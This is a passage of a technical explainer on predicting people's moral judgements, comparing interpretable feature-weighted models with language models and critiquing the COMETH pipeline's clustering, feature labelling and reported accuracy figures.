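# Interpretable feature-weighted models and post-hoc explanation of language models in predicting moral judgements that depend on context

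## What is being predicted, and what would explain the prediction?

In moral judgement prediction, a task on the border of machine learning and moral psychology, a program forecasts how people will judge an act from a description of the act and its circumstances. The circumstances matter a great deal. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) asked US residents whether someone could break a familiar rule, such as the one against cutting in line. 4 of 86 people said that a traveller whose flight left in three hours could skip to the front, while 76 of 86 said that a diabetic customer who urgently needed sugar could.

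People blame or support cutting in line depending on the circumstances, so it is a context-dependent action, as are lying, stealing and killing. A contextual feature is a circumstance that can be described, such as an urgent medical need. Researchers usually code it as 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent.

Two broad kinds of model can predict moral judgements. A feature-weighted model uses a list of named features, each with a learned weight that anyone can read to help explain a prediction. An end-to-end language model goes straight from the scenario's text to a verdict, with no separate features to inspect.

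### Distributions and majority labels

People rarely all agree about a scenario, so the natural thing to predict is the verdict distribution: the share of people who give each answer. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, asked participants to answer Blame, Neutral or Support, and one of their scenarios has a farmer shooting a stranger who walks toward his barn late at night. About 59% supported the farmer, 24% were neutral and 18% blamed him. (The shares fit ten, four and three people out of seventeen. With so few respondents the standard error on the 59% is about 12 percentage points, so even the "true" distribution is a rough estimate.)

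Many studies reduce the distribution to its majority label, the verdict that most people chose. For the farmer that label is Support, which leaves out the seven people who answered differently. The reduction can also hide large differences between cases. Jin and colleagues studied three rules, including one they made up, a ban on cannonballing into the pool at a summer camp so that splashes don't ruin the art nearby. Asked about a small child who makes no noise but still a big splash, 31.67% said she could jump. That case gets the label 0, for "stick to the rule", and so does the case of the traveller with three hours to spare, whom fewer than 5% would let through.

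The disagreement is more than noise around a simple rule. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) analysed 301 people's answers about 25 reasons for cutting in line. If everyone followed a rule such as "you may cut unless you want the main thing the line is for", nearly everyone would give the same answer to each scenario. Instead, the share of people who approved varied gradually across scenarios.

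Which model scores better depends on the prediction target. Suppose one model gives the farmer a 0.95 chance of support and another gives him 0.60. Both count as correct under the alignment rate, the share of scenarios in which the predicted label is the one most people chose, but only the second is close to the proportion of people who supported him. Morlat and colleagues, who use the alignment rate, concede that a majority-label rule fits the ambiguity of moral judgement poorly.

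Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, scored language models against the distribution of human verdicts. They took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, put each one to a model as many times as there were human verdicts, and compared how often the model and the people answered "acceptable". The best single models, all since superseded, were off by 25 percentage points on average. They did well where people nearly all agreed. Where people split almost evenly, the gap for the GPT models grew to about 34 points, because the models often repeated one verdict, usually "acceptable". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar finding from the Moral Machine, a large survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. The larger models leaned the same way as people, but their preferences were almost deterministic.

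Benchmark designers can also avoid the problem by leaving out the hard cases. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) argues that an earlier comparison, which found language models superior to people, kept only the less ambiguous items because it used strict majority voting.

Whichever target a study uses, it is a fact about people. Awad and colleagues place their work in descriptive ethics, the study of what people think is right, rather than normative ethics, the study of what is right. A model that predicts 88% approval for the diabetic customer is correct if about 88% of the people in question approve, and such a prediction can be correct even for a population whose views are abhorrent. Researchers have blurred this distinction before. Delphi, a language model trained on 1.75 million judgements, mostly from educated US crowd workers, drew criticism, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*,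 partly because its makers presented it as a possible future source of moral judgement as well as a description of its data.

### A verdict from weights

Suppose a doctor ends the life of a terminally ill patient who has clearly asked for this, and the doctor will inherit the patient's house. Will people support the act? To keep the arithmetic short, this example allows only two answers, support and no support.

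A feature-weighted model needs the case as features. Two will do here, "explicit consent" and "financial gain", and both are present. A weight is the amount that a feature adds to a running score when it is present. The numbers in this example are invented: a baseline of 0.2 that applies to every case, +1.5 for consent and −2.0 for gain. The score is

$$z = 0.2 + 1.5\,x_{\text{consent}} - 2.0\,x_{\text{gain}}$$

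where each $x$ is 1 or 0. A score can be any number at all, whereas a probability has to lie between 0 and 1, so the model passes the score through the logistic function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A score of zero becomes 0.5, large positive scores approach 1 and large negative ones approach 0.

| Explicit consent | Financial gain | Score | Probability of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
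| 1 | 0 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.8 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.43 |

The last row shows the doctor's case. The predicted probability of support is 0.43, so the predicted label is "no support". The probability is this low because the inheritance lowered the score by 2.0, consent raised it by only 1.5, and the baseline was too small to make up the difference. Without the inheritance, the probability rises to 0.85. A copy of a case with a feature changed in this way is called a counterfactual, and for this model a reader can calculate its probability by hand.

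The weights still need careful reading. As Molnar points out in *Interpretation*, a weight in such a model shifts the logarithm of the odds by a fixed amount, not the probability. The odds are the probability of support divided by the probability of no support. Consent multiplies them by $e^{1.5}$, about 4.5, with or without the inheritance, but the resulting change in probability depends on the starting point. If the baseline were 3 instead of 0.2, consent alone would raise the probability only from 0.95 to 0.99. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) calls the interpretation of these weights "unwieldy", even though logistic regression is one of the simplest models of this kind.

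With three verdicts instead of two, the model computes a score for each verdict, and the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities. It raises $e$ to each score and divides each result by the sum of all three. For example, scores of 1, 0 and −1 for Support, Neutral and Blame become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Real weights come from data. Training looks for the weights that give the observed verdicts a high likelihood, which is the probability that the model assigns to those verdicts. Say ten people judge the version with consent and no inheritance, and eight of them support it. With the weights above, the likelihood of their ten answers is $0.85^8 \times 0.15^2$, or about 0.006. If the consent weight were zero, the model would give each supporter a probability of 0.55 and the likelihood would fall to about 0.0017. So these answers favour a positive weight on consent.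 (Software usually minimises the negative logarithm of the likelihood, which comes to the same thing and avoids multiplying hundreds of small numbers.)

With a small dataset, a weight can grow without limit during training. If every person who saw a case with consent happened to support it, increasing the consent weight would always raise the likelihood. Regularisation prevents this by penalising large weights. The common L2 form adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the training loss, so a weight grows only while the improvement in fit outweighs the added penalty.

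COMETH, the pipeline that Morlat and colleagues built, combines a softmax, a likelihood and an L2 penalty, though its softmax runs over groups of similarly judged scenarios rather than over the verdicts. A language model sets each feature to one or zero, so the arithmetic above explains every step from the features to the verdict, but not how the features got their values.

### A verdict with a reason attached

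An end-to-end language model can instead be given the doctor's case as plain text and instructed to answer and then give a reason. An invented but typical reply would be "No support", followed by a sentence stating that the doctor's stake in the inheritance outweighs the patient's consent. The way the model works does not guarantee that the inheritance affected the verdict, even though the reason is sensible and matches the arithmetic in the table.

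A language model produces text one small piece at a time, using billions of learned numbers to turn everything written so far into a probability for every possible next piece. None of these numbers carries a label like "consent". The model generates the verdict first, then generates the reason with the verdict as part of its input. The reason is therefore a likely continuation of a text that already contains a verdict against the doctor, and human writers are very likely to cite a conflict of interest after such a verdict. The verdict itself might have depended on the inheritance, the mere mention of ending a life, or the order in which the instructions listed the possible answers.

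Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) go further in *From Plausible to Actionable*, arguing that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, so genuine introspection is unlikely. That may be too strong as a general claim, since later steps of the computation can use intermediate results from earlier ones. A model could in principle report accurately on how it produced an output, but ordinary training rewards reasons that read well, whether or not they are accurate.

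When a model is asked for its reason before its verdict, the reasoning becomes part of the input to the verdict and can influence it, but so can the rest of the input. The stated reason may therefore not fully explain the verdict. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that asking for an explanation may itself change the decision.

A reason of this sort is a post-hoc explanation, which means it comes from something other than the computation that made the prediction, usually afterwards. There are several kinds of post-hoc explanation.

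- Feature attribution gives each word or phrase of the input a score for its influence on the output, often in the form of a heat-map over the text.
- A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate the complicated one, and the well-known method LIME fits one to the outputs for many altered copies of a single case.
- Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the model's internal representations and the steps of its computation.
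- A self-explanation is the model's own account of its answer in ordinary language, like the sentence about the inheritance.
- A chain of thought is a self-explanation that the model writes out before the answer, as intermediate reasoning.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the prediction. An explanation can have either without the other. The paper gives the example of a system with an extra component that learns to write explanations by imitating ones that people wrote. These explanations will sound convincing, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the system made its prediction.

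The difference matters when someone relies on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the model reached it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge would probably have been more careful without any explanation.

They therefore argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people do their work without being faithful. They describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon do better with it because the nicer-looking highlights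 go with correct answers, but none of the highlights accurately shows what drove the output.

Researchers can check an explanation's consequences. If an explanation attributes the verdict to the inheritance, they can delete the inheritance from the input and see whether the verdict changes. Such tests rely on assumptions, for instance that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every method to fail in some cases, since an explanation simplifies the thing it explains, and they would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which inputs, than simply whether it is faithful.

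In their view, even the claim that a transparent model is "inherently interpretable" needs to be checked. The check is trivial for the two-feature model above, because the model only computes a sum. The claim needs more evidence for a real pipeline with a language model at the front end.

### Accuracy, new cases and true explanations

A model's accuracy, its ability to stay accurate on new cases, and the truth of its explanations are separate, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

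*Beyond Human Judgment* describes language models that match human moral labels closely, given enough training data, but do poorly on text from another domain. A feature-weighted model could fail in the same way. Its weights for consent and gain might be perfect for every scenario in the training set, but it might have no feature for pressure. If a new scenario describes a patient who asked to die after weeks of pressure from relatives, the model returns 0.85, as it does for any case with consent and no money.

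Agreement on verdicts is also weak evidence of agreement on grounds. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), people and language models judged the same 500 moral items and, for many of their judgements, picked the grounds from fixed lists. The three strongest models matched the majority label on 88 to 89% of items, about as often as the human annotators agreed with one another, but the grounds matched less well. In one item, a driver who is reminded to pay cash at a toll booth answers that the car is stolen. All the people and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three people marked it as irrelevant to the toll, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Across all items of this type, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the strongest models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

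This result has two limitations. First, people also differed from each other in the moral principles they chose for these items. The overlap between two people was 0.265 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly more than the 0.235 between a person and a model. Second, Machidon and colleagues say the models' stated reasons are not evidence of what caused their verdicts. The study therefore shows that the same label can come with different stated reasons, but leaves open whether those reasons are faithful.

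An explanation can be faithful even when the prediction is wrong. If only a fifth of people supported the doctor who had consent and no inheritance, the model's 0.85 would be badly wrong, but "0.2 plus 1.5" would still be an exact account of how the model reached it. That error would be easy to trace because the consent weight is plainly too high. By contrast, Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which mistakes were harder to notice because people found language models' explanations of their own answers convincing even when the answers were wrong.

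## How does a feature-weighted model of moral context work?

The doctor example took its two features and their weights as given. COMETH (Contextual Organization of Moral Evaluation from Textual Human inputs) gets both from a survey and a language model. It uses the weights to place a scenario in a moral context, whereas the doctor example added them up to reach a verdict. A moral context is a group of scenarios that involve the same action and for which people gave each verdict in similar proportions. COMETH predicts the most common verdict in that group.

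Morlat and colleagues build the model in four steps. First, they collect human judgements of 300 scenarios. A language model then extracts the action from each scenario, so that the later steps compare thefts only with other thefts. Next, a clustering algorithm sorts the scenarios for each action into moral contexts, using only the judgements. Finally, a language model describes the contexts with features, and a statistical model learns how much weight to give each feature. A new scenario has no judgements, so the model has to use its features to assign it to a context.

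### The scenarios and the people who judged them

Every scenario involves someone breaking a moral rule. The philosopher Bernard Gert proposed ten rules as the core of what he called common morality, and Morlat and colleagues used three of them, with two actions for each:

| Rule | Actions |
|---|---|
| Do not kill | Euthanasia; killing to protect someone or something |
| Do not deceive | Lying to support someone; lying out of self-interest |
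| Do not break the law | Stealing; taking part in an illegal protest |

The actions come from an existing collection of dilemmas in which neither option is clearly better. Morlat and colleagues kept the dilemmas where one option broke exactly one of Gert's rules, picked two at random for each rule, and had the language model GPT-4 restate the central act in general terms. In one dilemma, a doctor has to decide about a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak and whose family has asked for the suffering to end. GPT-4 restated the act as performing euthanasia on someone who cannot express consent.

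They then produced fifty versions of each action, partly by prompting GPT-4 and partly by rewriting scenarios by hand. Each version describes a third party who has already acted, so participants' judgements may differ from what they would do themselves.

The 101 participants took the survey online in English or French. Their average age was about 35, and 79 of them were Spanish or French, so the "human judgement" here comes from a small and mostly southern and western European group. The participants were in six groups, and each group judged its own fifty scenarios. On average, sixteen or seventeen people judged each scenario, which makes about 5,050 judgements if everyone finished.

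Each group judged about eight scenarios for each action, so two euthanasia scenarios may have been judged by entirely different people. Suppose one group contains several people who object to euthanasia in all circumstances. The eight or so euthanasia scenarios in that group will all receive more blame than similar scenarios elsewhere, and the clustering algorithm cannot distinguish this from a real difference in circumstances. Even with random assignment, such an imbalance is fairly likely in groups of seventeen.

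### Finding the action

COMETH groups scenarios by action before sorting them by people's judgements. Otherwise, a lie to a child and a case of euthanasia could end up together just because similar shares of people judged them blameworthy.

A language model receives each scenario with an instruction to name the act and ignore its target, motive, consequences and location. Morlat and colleagues tried five wordings of the instruction on three open models (Mistral 7B, Llama 8B and Qwen 80B, where B means billion parameters). For one scenario about a doctor and a terminally ill adult, Llama 8B produced "Performs euthanasia" with one wording and "To euthanize" with another. When asked for a single word, it produced "Administer", which could equally describe giving a flu vaccine.

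A smaller model then converts each short phrase into an embedding, a long list of numbers that work like coordinates. Phrases with similar meanings get nearby coordinates, so "inject lethal drugs" should be near "perform euthanasia" even though they share no words.

The K-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into groups. It starts with a chosen number of centres and assigns every phrase to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its phrases, reassigns the phrases, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The researchers chose six centres because they had written six actions.

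How well the groups match the intended actions depends on the wording. The adjusted Rand index, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would give, ranges from 0.43 for Llama 8B with one-word answers to 0.90 for the best combination. These errors do not seem to have carried over into the later steps, which most likely used the intended groups. The scores that Morlat and colleagues report for the complete pipeline are all multiples of 0.02 for each action, which is what exactly fifty scenarios per action would produce, and imperfect groups would rarely have exactly fifty members each.

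### Sorting scenarios by their judgements

The next component, the Probabilistic Context Learner, processes the scenarios for a single action one at a time. It adapts a reinforcement learning method in which a program keeps several models of its environment and adds a new one when none of them fits. Here each "model" is a moral context, represented by the shares of Blame, Neutral and Support among its scenarios. This stage does not use the text of the scenarios.

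The first scenario opens a context of its own. For every later scenario, the learner measures how far the scenario's shares are from those of each existing context, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D_{KL}(P, Q) = \sum_{r} P(r)\,\log\frac{P(r)}{Q(r)}$$

Here $P$ is the scenario's distribution, $Q$ is the context's, and $r$ runs over the three answers. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Multiplying it by the number of judges gives the logarithm of how many times more likely their answers are under $P$ than under $Q$.

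If the smallest divergence is below 0.12, the model adds the scenario to the context with that divergence and updates the context's shares to reflect the addition. Otherwise, the model creates a new context for the scenario.

The farmer who shot a stranger near his barn shows how this works. His shares were 0.176 for Blame, 0.235 for Neutral and 0.588 for Support. The context that he joined, C1, has shares of 0.081, 0.332 and 0.587. The three answers contribute

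$$0.176\ln\frac{0.176}{0.081} + 0.235\ln\frac{0.235}{0.332} + 0.588\ln\frac{0.588}{0.587} \approx 0.1366 - 0.0812 + 0.0010 = 0.0564$$

This is less than half the threshold, so he fits comfortably. The paper does not specify the base of the logarithm, but with base 2 the result would be 0.081, which is still below the threshold. The shares given for C1 already include the farmer's own, so the divergence when he arrived would have been a little different. A divergence of 0.0564 means that his seventeen judges' answers are only about 2.6 times more probable under his own shares than under C1's, which is a small difference given that this comparison always favours his own shares.

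If a context contains no blame, $Q(r)$ is zero for that answer and the measure has no finite value. Morlat and colleagues therefore add 0.00001 to every share and rescale, which keeps the result finite, though it can still be very large.

Suppose the first scenario receives seventeen votes of Support, and the second receives sixteen votes of Support and one of Blame. The divergence is about 0.45, nearly four times the threshold, so the single Blame vote causes the model to create a new context for the second scenario. If the same two scenarios arrive in the opposite order, the divergence is 0.06, which is below the threshold, and the later scenario joins the earlier one's context.

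### Merging contexts

A second rule repairs many of these splits. Whenever a scenario joins or opens a context, the learner compares every pair of contexts for that action, using what Morlat and colleagues call a semi-weighted Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$D_{swJS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(P,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(Q,M), \qquad M = \frac{N_P P + N_Q Q}{N_P + N_Q}$$

$M$ is the distribution of the two contexts combined, weighted by their sizes, $N_P$ and $N_Q$. The formula takes the unweighted average of the two contexts' distances from $M$. If the result is below 0.03, the contexts merge.

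In the example with the single dissenter, the combined distribution $M$ has a blame share of about 0.03. $M$ is nonzero wherever either of its parts is, so the result can't become infinite as the Kullback-Leibler divergence did. The result is about 0.021, and the two contexts merge immediately. Both orders of arrival therefore lead to one context, although that won't be true of every set of scenarios.

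"Semi-weighted" means that the sizes of the contexts affect the combination $M$ but not the final average. If they affected both, a context with one scenario would hardly count next to a context with thirty, and the distance between them would be small unless people had judged them very differently. The small context could then be merged into the large one even if it was clearly different. With the unweighted average, a small context can stay separate from a large one if people judged its scenarios differently enough.

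When two distributions are fairly similar and no answer has a probability close to zero, the Jensen-Shannon measure for two contexts of equal size is about a quarter of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A merging threshold of 0.03 then corresponds to a divergence of 0.12, which is also the threshold for joining. When one context is much larger than the other, the measure rises to about half the divergence, so the two contexts are merged only when the divergence is below about 0.06.

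The learner produces four contexts for euthanasia, five each for killing to protect and for lying out of self-interest, and six for each of the other three actions. That makes 32 contexts for 300 scenarios, or just over nine scenarios per context.

### Tuning the two thresholds

Morlat and colleagues chose the thresholds using artificial data, for which they knew the correct grouping. They defined five "canonical" distributions to represent the main patterns they expected in the survey, such as an even split between the three answers. They drew thirty samples from each distribution, giving 150 artificial scenarios. A good pair of thresholds should sort these into exactly five contexts, one for each distribution.

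They then tried threshold values between 0.01 and 0.4 and gave each combination a loss to minimise:

$$\text{Loss} = \text{EMD}_{\text{penalised}} + 0.6\,|n - 5| + 0.6\,\left|1 - \frac{1}{H}\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of contexts, and $H$ is their homogeneity, the share of a context's samples that come from its most common source. The remaining term uses the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Unlike the Kullback-Leibler divergence, it accounts for the order of the answers, so a shift from Blame to Support counts twice as much as a shift from Blame to Neutral. The distance between the farmer and C1 is 0.097, mostly because more people blamed the farmer. The penalty applies when several contexts resemble the same source.

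The learner recovered the five sources perfectly with thresholds of 0.12 for joining and 0.03 for merging. It also passed a control test in which all the samples were noisy copies of one distribution, so the right answer was a single context. The paper is not entirely consistent about how the thresholds were chosen. A caption puts the best merging thresholds between 0.005 and 0.02, but the researchers used 0.03.

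A more serious concern is that each artificial scenario had 1,000 judgements, while real ones have about seventeen. With 1,000 judgements, the observed shares are almost exactly the true ones, so a scenario that belongs in a context easily meets the threshold of 0.12. With seventeen, chance alone can move the observed shares far from the true ones.

If a scenario's true distribution is exactly that of C1, a sample of seventeen answers will still diverge from C1 by 0.12 or more about one time in six, counting over all possible splits. The scenario would then join a different context or open a new one by chance alone. With 1,000 answers this would almost never happen. Some of the 32 contexts may therefore reflect who happened to be in a group of judges. The artificial tests can't rule this out, and repeating them with samples of seventeen would have been more informative.

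### Naming the features

At this stage, COMETH has grouped scenarios with similar judgements but has not identified what else the scenarios in each group share. They may share little. For example, one of the contexts for stealing includes both a father with starving children and a soldier who takes enemy rations.

A language model now receives the scenarios for one action, already sorted into contexts, and must name five features for each context. It is instructed to write short noun phrases that describe something observable, apply to several scenarios in the context, and do not fit the other contexts. It is also told not to use words such as "good" or "justified", because a feature like "justified killing" would restate the verdict.

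Morlat and colleagues wrote three versions of these instructions. One asks for the features directly. Another asks the model to list everything that recurs in a context and then select the most frequent and distinctive items. The third includes a worked example with two groups of thefts. In one group, starving people take bread or fruit, with features such as "Survival motivation" and "Lack of money", and in the other, people take jewellery or electronics, with features such as "High-value items".

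The same language model then goes through all the scenarios for the action and marks each feature as present (1) or absent (0). These are some of the marks for the father and the soldier:

| Feature | Father with starving children | Soldier who takes enemy rations |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent need | 1 | 1 |
| During disaster | 1 | 1 |
| From warehouses | 1 | 1 |
| Food for family | 1 | 0 |
| From neighbors | 1 | 0 |
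| Fruit from stall | 1 | 0 |
| Snacks from cafeteria | 1 | 0 |
| Military supply theft | 0 | 1 |
| Personal gain | 0 | 0 |

"Urgent need" is a useful feature because it applies to both men and could plausibly explain why people judged them alike. Other marks look wrong. A father is unlikely to steal from his neighbours, a warehouse, a fruit stall and a cafeteria in a single theft, so the model probably gave a 1 to anything loosely connected with food.

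The complete list for stealing has 25 features, and some of them, such as "Bicycle for transport", "Toys from peers" and "Smartphone after hours", seem to describe one scenario each. The instructions asked for features that several scenarios share. But when a context has only eight or nine members, and they have nothing in common except their judgements, there may not be five such features to find. (Twenty-five features would fit five contexts, while the paper's own count for stealing is six. The number may have varied between runs.)

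One of the farmer's marks is similarly surprising. He has a 1 for "Late at night" and "Rural barn", which are both in the text. He also has a 1 for "Armed attacker", although the scenario describes only a stranger walking toward the barn, and it is the farmer who has the gun. The feature-weighted model therefore applied whatever weight it had learned for armed attackers because of a circumstance that the language model added.

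It isn't clear exactly how the researchers asked for the marks. The appendix has a heading for the feature evaluation prompt, but the prompt below it is for judging the scenario as Support, Blame or Neutral, which couldn't produce a list of ones and zeros. Presumably it's the wrong prompt.

### From features to a context

The last component learns to predict a scenario's context from its row of ones and zeros. It builds a profile of each context from how often each feature appears in that context's scenarios, taking into account how common the context is. It then gives the scenario a score for each context, which is higher when the scenario's features match that context's profile. A softmax turns these scores into a probability for each context.

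Morlat and colleagues describe the score only in words, as a log-likelihood with a learnable importance weight for each feature. The simplest function that fits this description is

$$s_k = \sum_j w_j\,\big[x_j \ln f_{jk} + (1 - x_j)\ln(1 - f_{jk})\big]$$

where $s_k$ is the scenario's score for context $k$, $x_j$ is 1 or 0, $f_{jk}$ is the frequency of feature $j$ in context $k$, and $w_j$ is the weight. This is a guess, but it is useful for seeing how weights and profiles could work together. Say that 80% of the scenarios in one euthanasia context mention explicit consent, against 10% in another. A new scenario that mentions it gains $\ln 0.8 - \ln 0.1 \approx 2.08$ on the first context relative to the second, if the weight is 1. With a weight of 0.5 it gains half as much, and with a weight of zero the feature has no effect. The profile determines which context benefits, and the weight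 determines by how much.

COMETH can't be using exactly this function with positive weights. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so every score would be zero or less, but three of the farmer's five scores are positive. Perhaps some weights are negative, or perhaps the function compares each context's frequencies with those of the whole dataset. Without the formula, nobody can recalculate a score from the features, which limits people's ability to inspect the model, its main advantage.

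The training procedure is clearer. It looks for the weights that make the known contexts of the training scenarios as probable as possible, with an L2 penalty on large weights:

$$\text{minimise} \quad -\sum_i \ln p_i(k_i) + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2$$

Here $k_i$ is the context that the learner assigned to scenario $i$, $p_i(k_i)$ is the softmax probability of that context, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because an action with five contexts has 25 features and only 50 scenarios. To test the result, Morlat and colleagues repeat the fitting 25 times for each action, each time leaving out two scenarios and predicting their contexts.

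The target of this training is the context, not the verdict. The loss is the same whether the model confuses two contexts that both lean toward Support or confuses one that leans toward Support with one that leans toward Blame. A feature can therefore get a large weight by separating two groups that lead to the same prediction.

### The farmer's scores

For killing to protect there are five contexts, and the farmer gets a score for each of them. The paper gives the scores, and the softmax does the rest:

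| Context | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1.020 | 2.77 | 0.38 |
| C2 | 0.437 | 1.55 | 0.21 |
| C3 | −0.273 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| C4 | 0.740 | 2.10 | 0.28 |
| C5 | −1.685 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

C1 has the highest probability, so COMETH places the farmer there. The most common verdict in C1 is Support, with a share of 0.587, so COMETH predicts Support. Ten of the seventeen judges also chose Support. The farmer had already been assigned to C1 based on the human judgements, so the features and the judgements gave the same context.

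This example illustrates how the pipeline works, as Morlat and colleagues intend, but the model was far from certain. It gave C1 a probability of only 0.38. C1's score is just 0.28 higher than C4's, which makes C1 about 1.3 times as probable. If a single feature contributes more than 0.28 to that lead, changing its mark from 1 to 0 would move the farmer to C4. "Armed attacker" might be such a feature, but we can't tell from the trace because it gives only the total scores, not each feature's contribution.

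COMETH discards this uncertainty when it picks the top context. A more cautious design would average the verdict shares of all five contexts, each weighted by its probability. If C2 and C4 had high shares of Blame, the average might favour Blame even though C1 was the most probable context. The average would also predict the whole distribution of answers rather than a single label.

### Reading the weights

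In the doctor example, a positive weight on consent meant that consent raised the probability of support in every case. COMETH's weights instead affect the verdict indirectly, by raising or lowering the scores of contexts. The verdict changes only if a different context scores highest and that context has a different most common verdict.

The main example in the paper is euthanasia. Morlat and colleagues plot the weights they obtained with Qwen 80B and explain that scenarios with the feature "explicit consent only" tend to go to the fourth context, where people's usual verdict is Support. The weight reflects only that the feature makes the fourth context more probable, and contains no information about whether people supported the scenarios there. The number four is an arbitrary label.

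Some invented numbers show how much can depend on the second step. Suppose a euthanasia scenario without consent has these scores, and that consent adds 1.5 to the fourth context and nothing to the others:

| Context | Most common verdict | Score without consent | Probability | Score with consent | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blame | 1.0 | 0.41 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Support | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
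| 3 | Neutral | 0.0 | 0.15 | 0.0 | 0.09 |
| 4 | Support | 0.2 | 0.19 | 1.7 | 0.50 |

Consent moves the scenario from context 1 to context 4, which changes the prediction from Blame to Support. If consent added only 0.6, context 4 would score 0.8 and stay behind context 1. The probability of context 4 would rise from 0.19 to 0.29, but the prediction would still be Blame, so someone who looked only at verdicts would conclude that consent made no difference. In a scenario where context 2 started ahead, consent's full 1.5 could move the scenario to context 4 without changing the prediction, because both contexts lead to Support.

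A softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same amount to all four contexts' scores would change nothing, so a feature that raises every score equally, even by a large amount, doesn't help tell the contexts apart. A feature helps only if it favours some contexts over others. In the example, consent multiplies the odds of context 4 against context 1 by $e^{1.5}$, about 4.5. This is the same rule as in the doctor example, applied to a pair of contexts instead of a pair of verdicts.

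Because COMETH predicts a verdict by way of a context, it can get one right and the other wrong. When Morlat and colleagues used handwritten features, the model found the correct context for 62% of the euthanasia scenarios but the correct verdict for 90%, since many of the wrong contexts had the right verdict.

The opposite error is possible too. For example, one person might blame a killing, nine judge it neutral and seven support it. This scenario's divergence from C1, the farmer's context, is about 0.08, so it can join that context. If the features later identify C1 correctly, COMETH will predict Support, although most of the judges said Neutral. The error would come from the clustering, not the feature weights, because the clustering put a scenario with a neutral majority in a group that leans toward support.

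## Did the feature-weighted model beat the language models?

Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH matched the majority label on about 60% of scenarios, while the same language models matched it on only about 30% when they judged the scenarios directly. COMETH scored higher overall, but the doubling depends on how one counts unreadable answers. Qwen 80B, the only model whose answers were all readable, scored about 45% on its own and 59% as part of COMETH. Qwen did better on its own for three of the six actions, even though only COMETH had learned from human judgements.

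### Where the 30% comes from

In the direct method, a language model reads a scenario and answers Support, Blame or Neutral. Morlat's team tried five wordings of this request on each of three models, giving fifteen sets of results. For COMETH, they tried three prompts for naming the features on each of the same models, giving nine.

The nine COMETH scores in the appendix average 0.59, which agrees with the headline. The fifteen direct scores average 0.44, which doesn't. (These are plain averages of the published figures. Every action has fifty scenarios, so each scenario counts equally.)

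Another table in the appendix probably explains the discrepancy. It lists an "error rate" for each model and wording, apparently the share of answers that didn't fit the requested format. With one wording, Llama 8B has an error rate of 1.00 on euthanasia, so none of its answers fit the format, yet its alignment rate for the same fifty scenarios is also 1.00. The alignment table therefore seems to count misformatted answers as matches. Subtracting the error rates from the alignment rates leaves an average of 0.30, the same as the headline figure.

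| Model | Direct alignment as listed | Error rate | Direct alignment minus errors | COMETH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

(Some of the direct scores for Llama and Mistral are odd hundredths, such as 0.27, which is impossible with one answer to each of fifty scenarios. The researchers may have averaged several runs, so the subtraction is only an approximate correction.)

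The headline result counts unreadable answers as misses. This makes more sense than counting them as matches, since an unreadable answer predicts nothing, but the comparison then partly measures how well a small model follows formatting instructions. More than a third of Llama's answers were unreadable, and the paper doesn't say what they contained. Llama might have refused to judge, or given a clear verdict in words that the scoring program didn't recognise. A researcher could fix the second problem by asking again or by limiting the output to the three permitted words. Even among Llama's readable answers, though, only about 24% matched the majority.

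The unreadable answers also undermine Morlat and colleagues' claim that COMETH depends less on the wording of a prompt than the direct method does. As evidence, they cite Llama's direct scores, which range from 0.41 to 0.64. The two highest come from the two wordings that also ask how confident the model is, and about half of Llama's answers to those were unreadable. After the subtraction, those two scores become Llama's lowest, at 0.09 and 0.11. Qwen's direct scores range only from 0.44 to 0.46, while its COMETH scores range from 0.57 to 0.63, so for Qwen the wording mattered slightly more with COMETH.

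### Qwen's results on the six actions

Qwen's results give the cleanest comparison because it always answered in the requested format. This table shows its average results across the five wordings of the direct request and across the three prompts for COMETH. The differences come from the unrounded averages.

| Action | Qwen alone | Qwen in COMETH | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 0.15 | 0.67 | +0.52 |
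| Stealing | 0.34 | 0.79 | +0.44 |
| Killing to protect | 0.54 | 0.91 | +0.37 |
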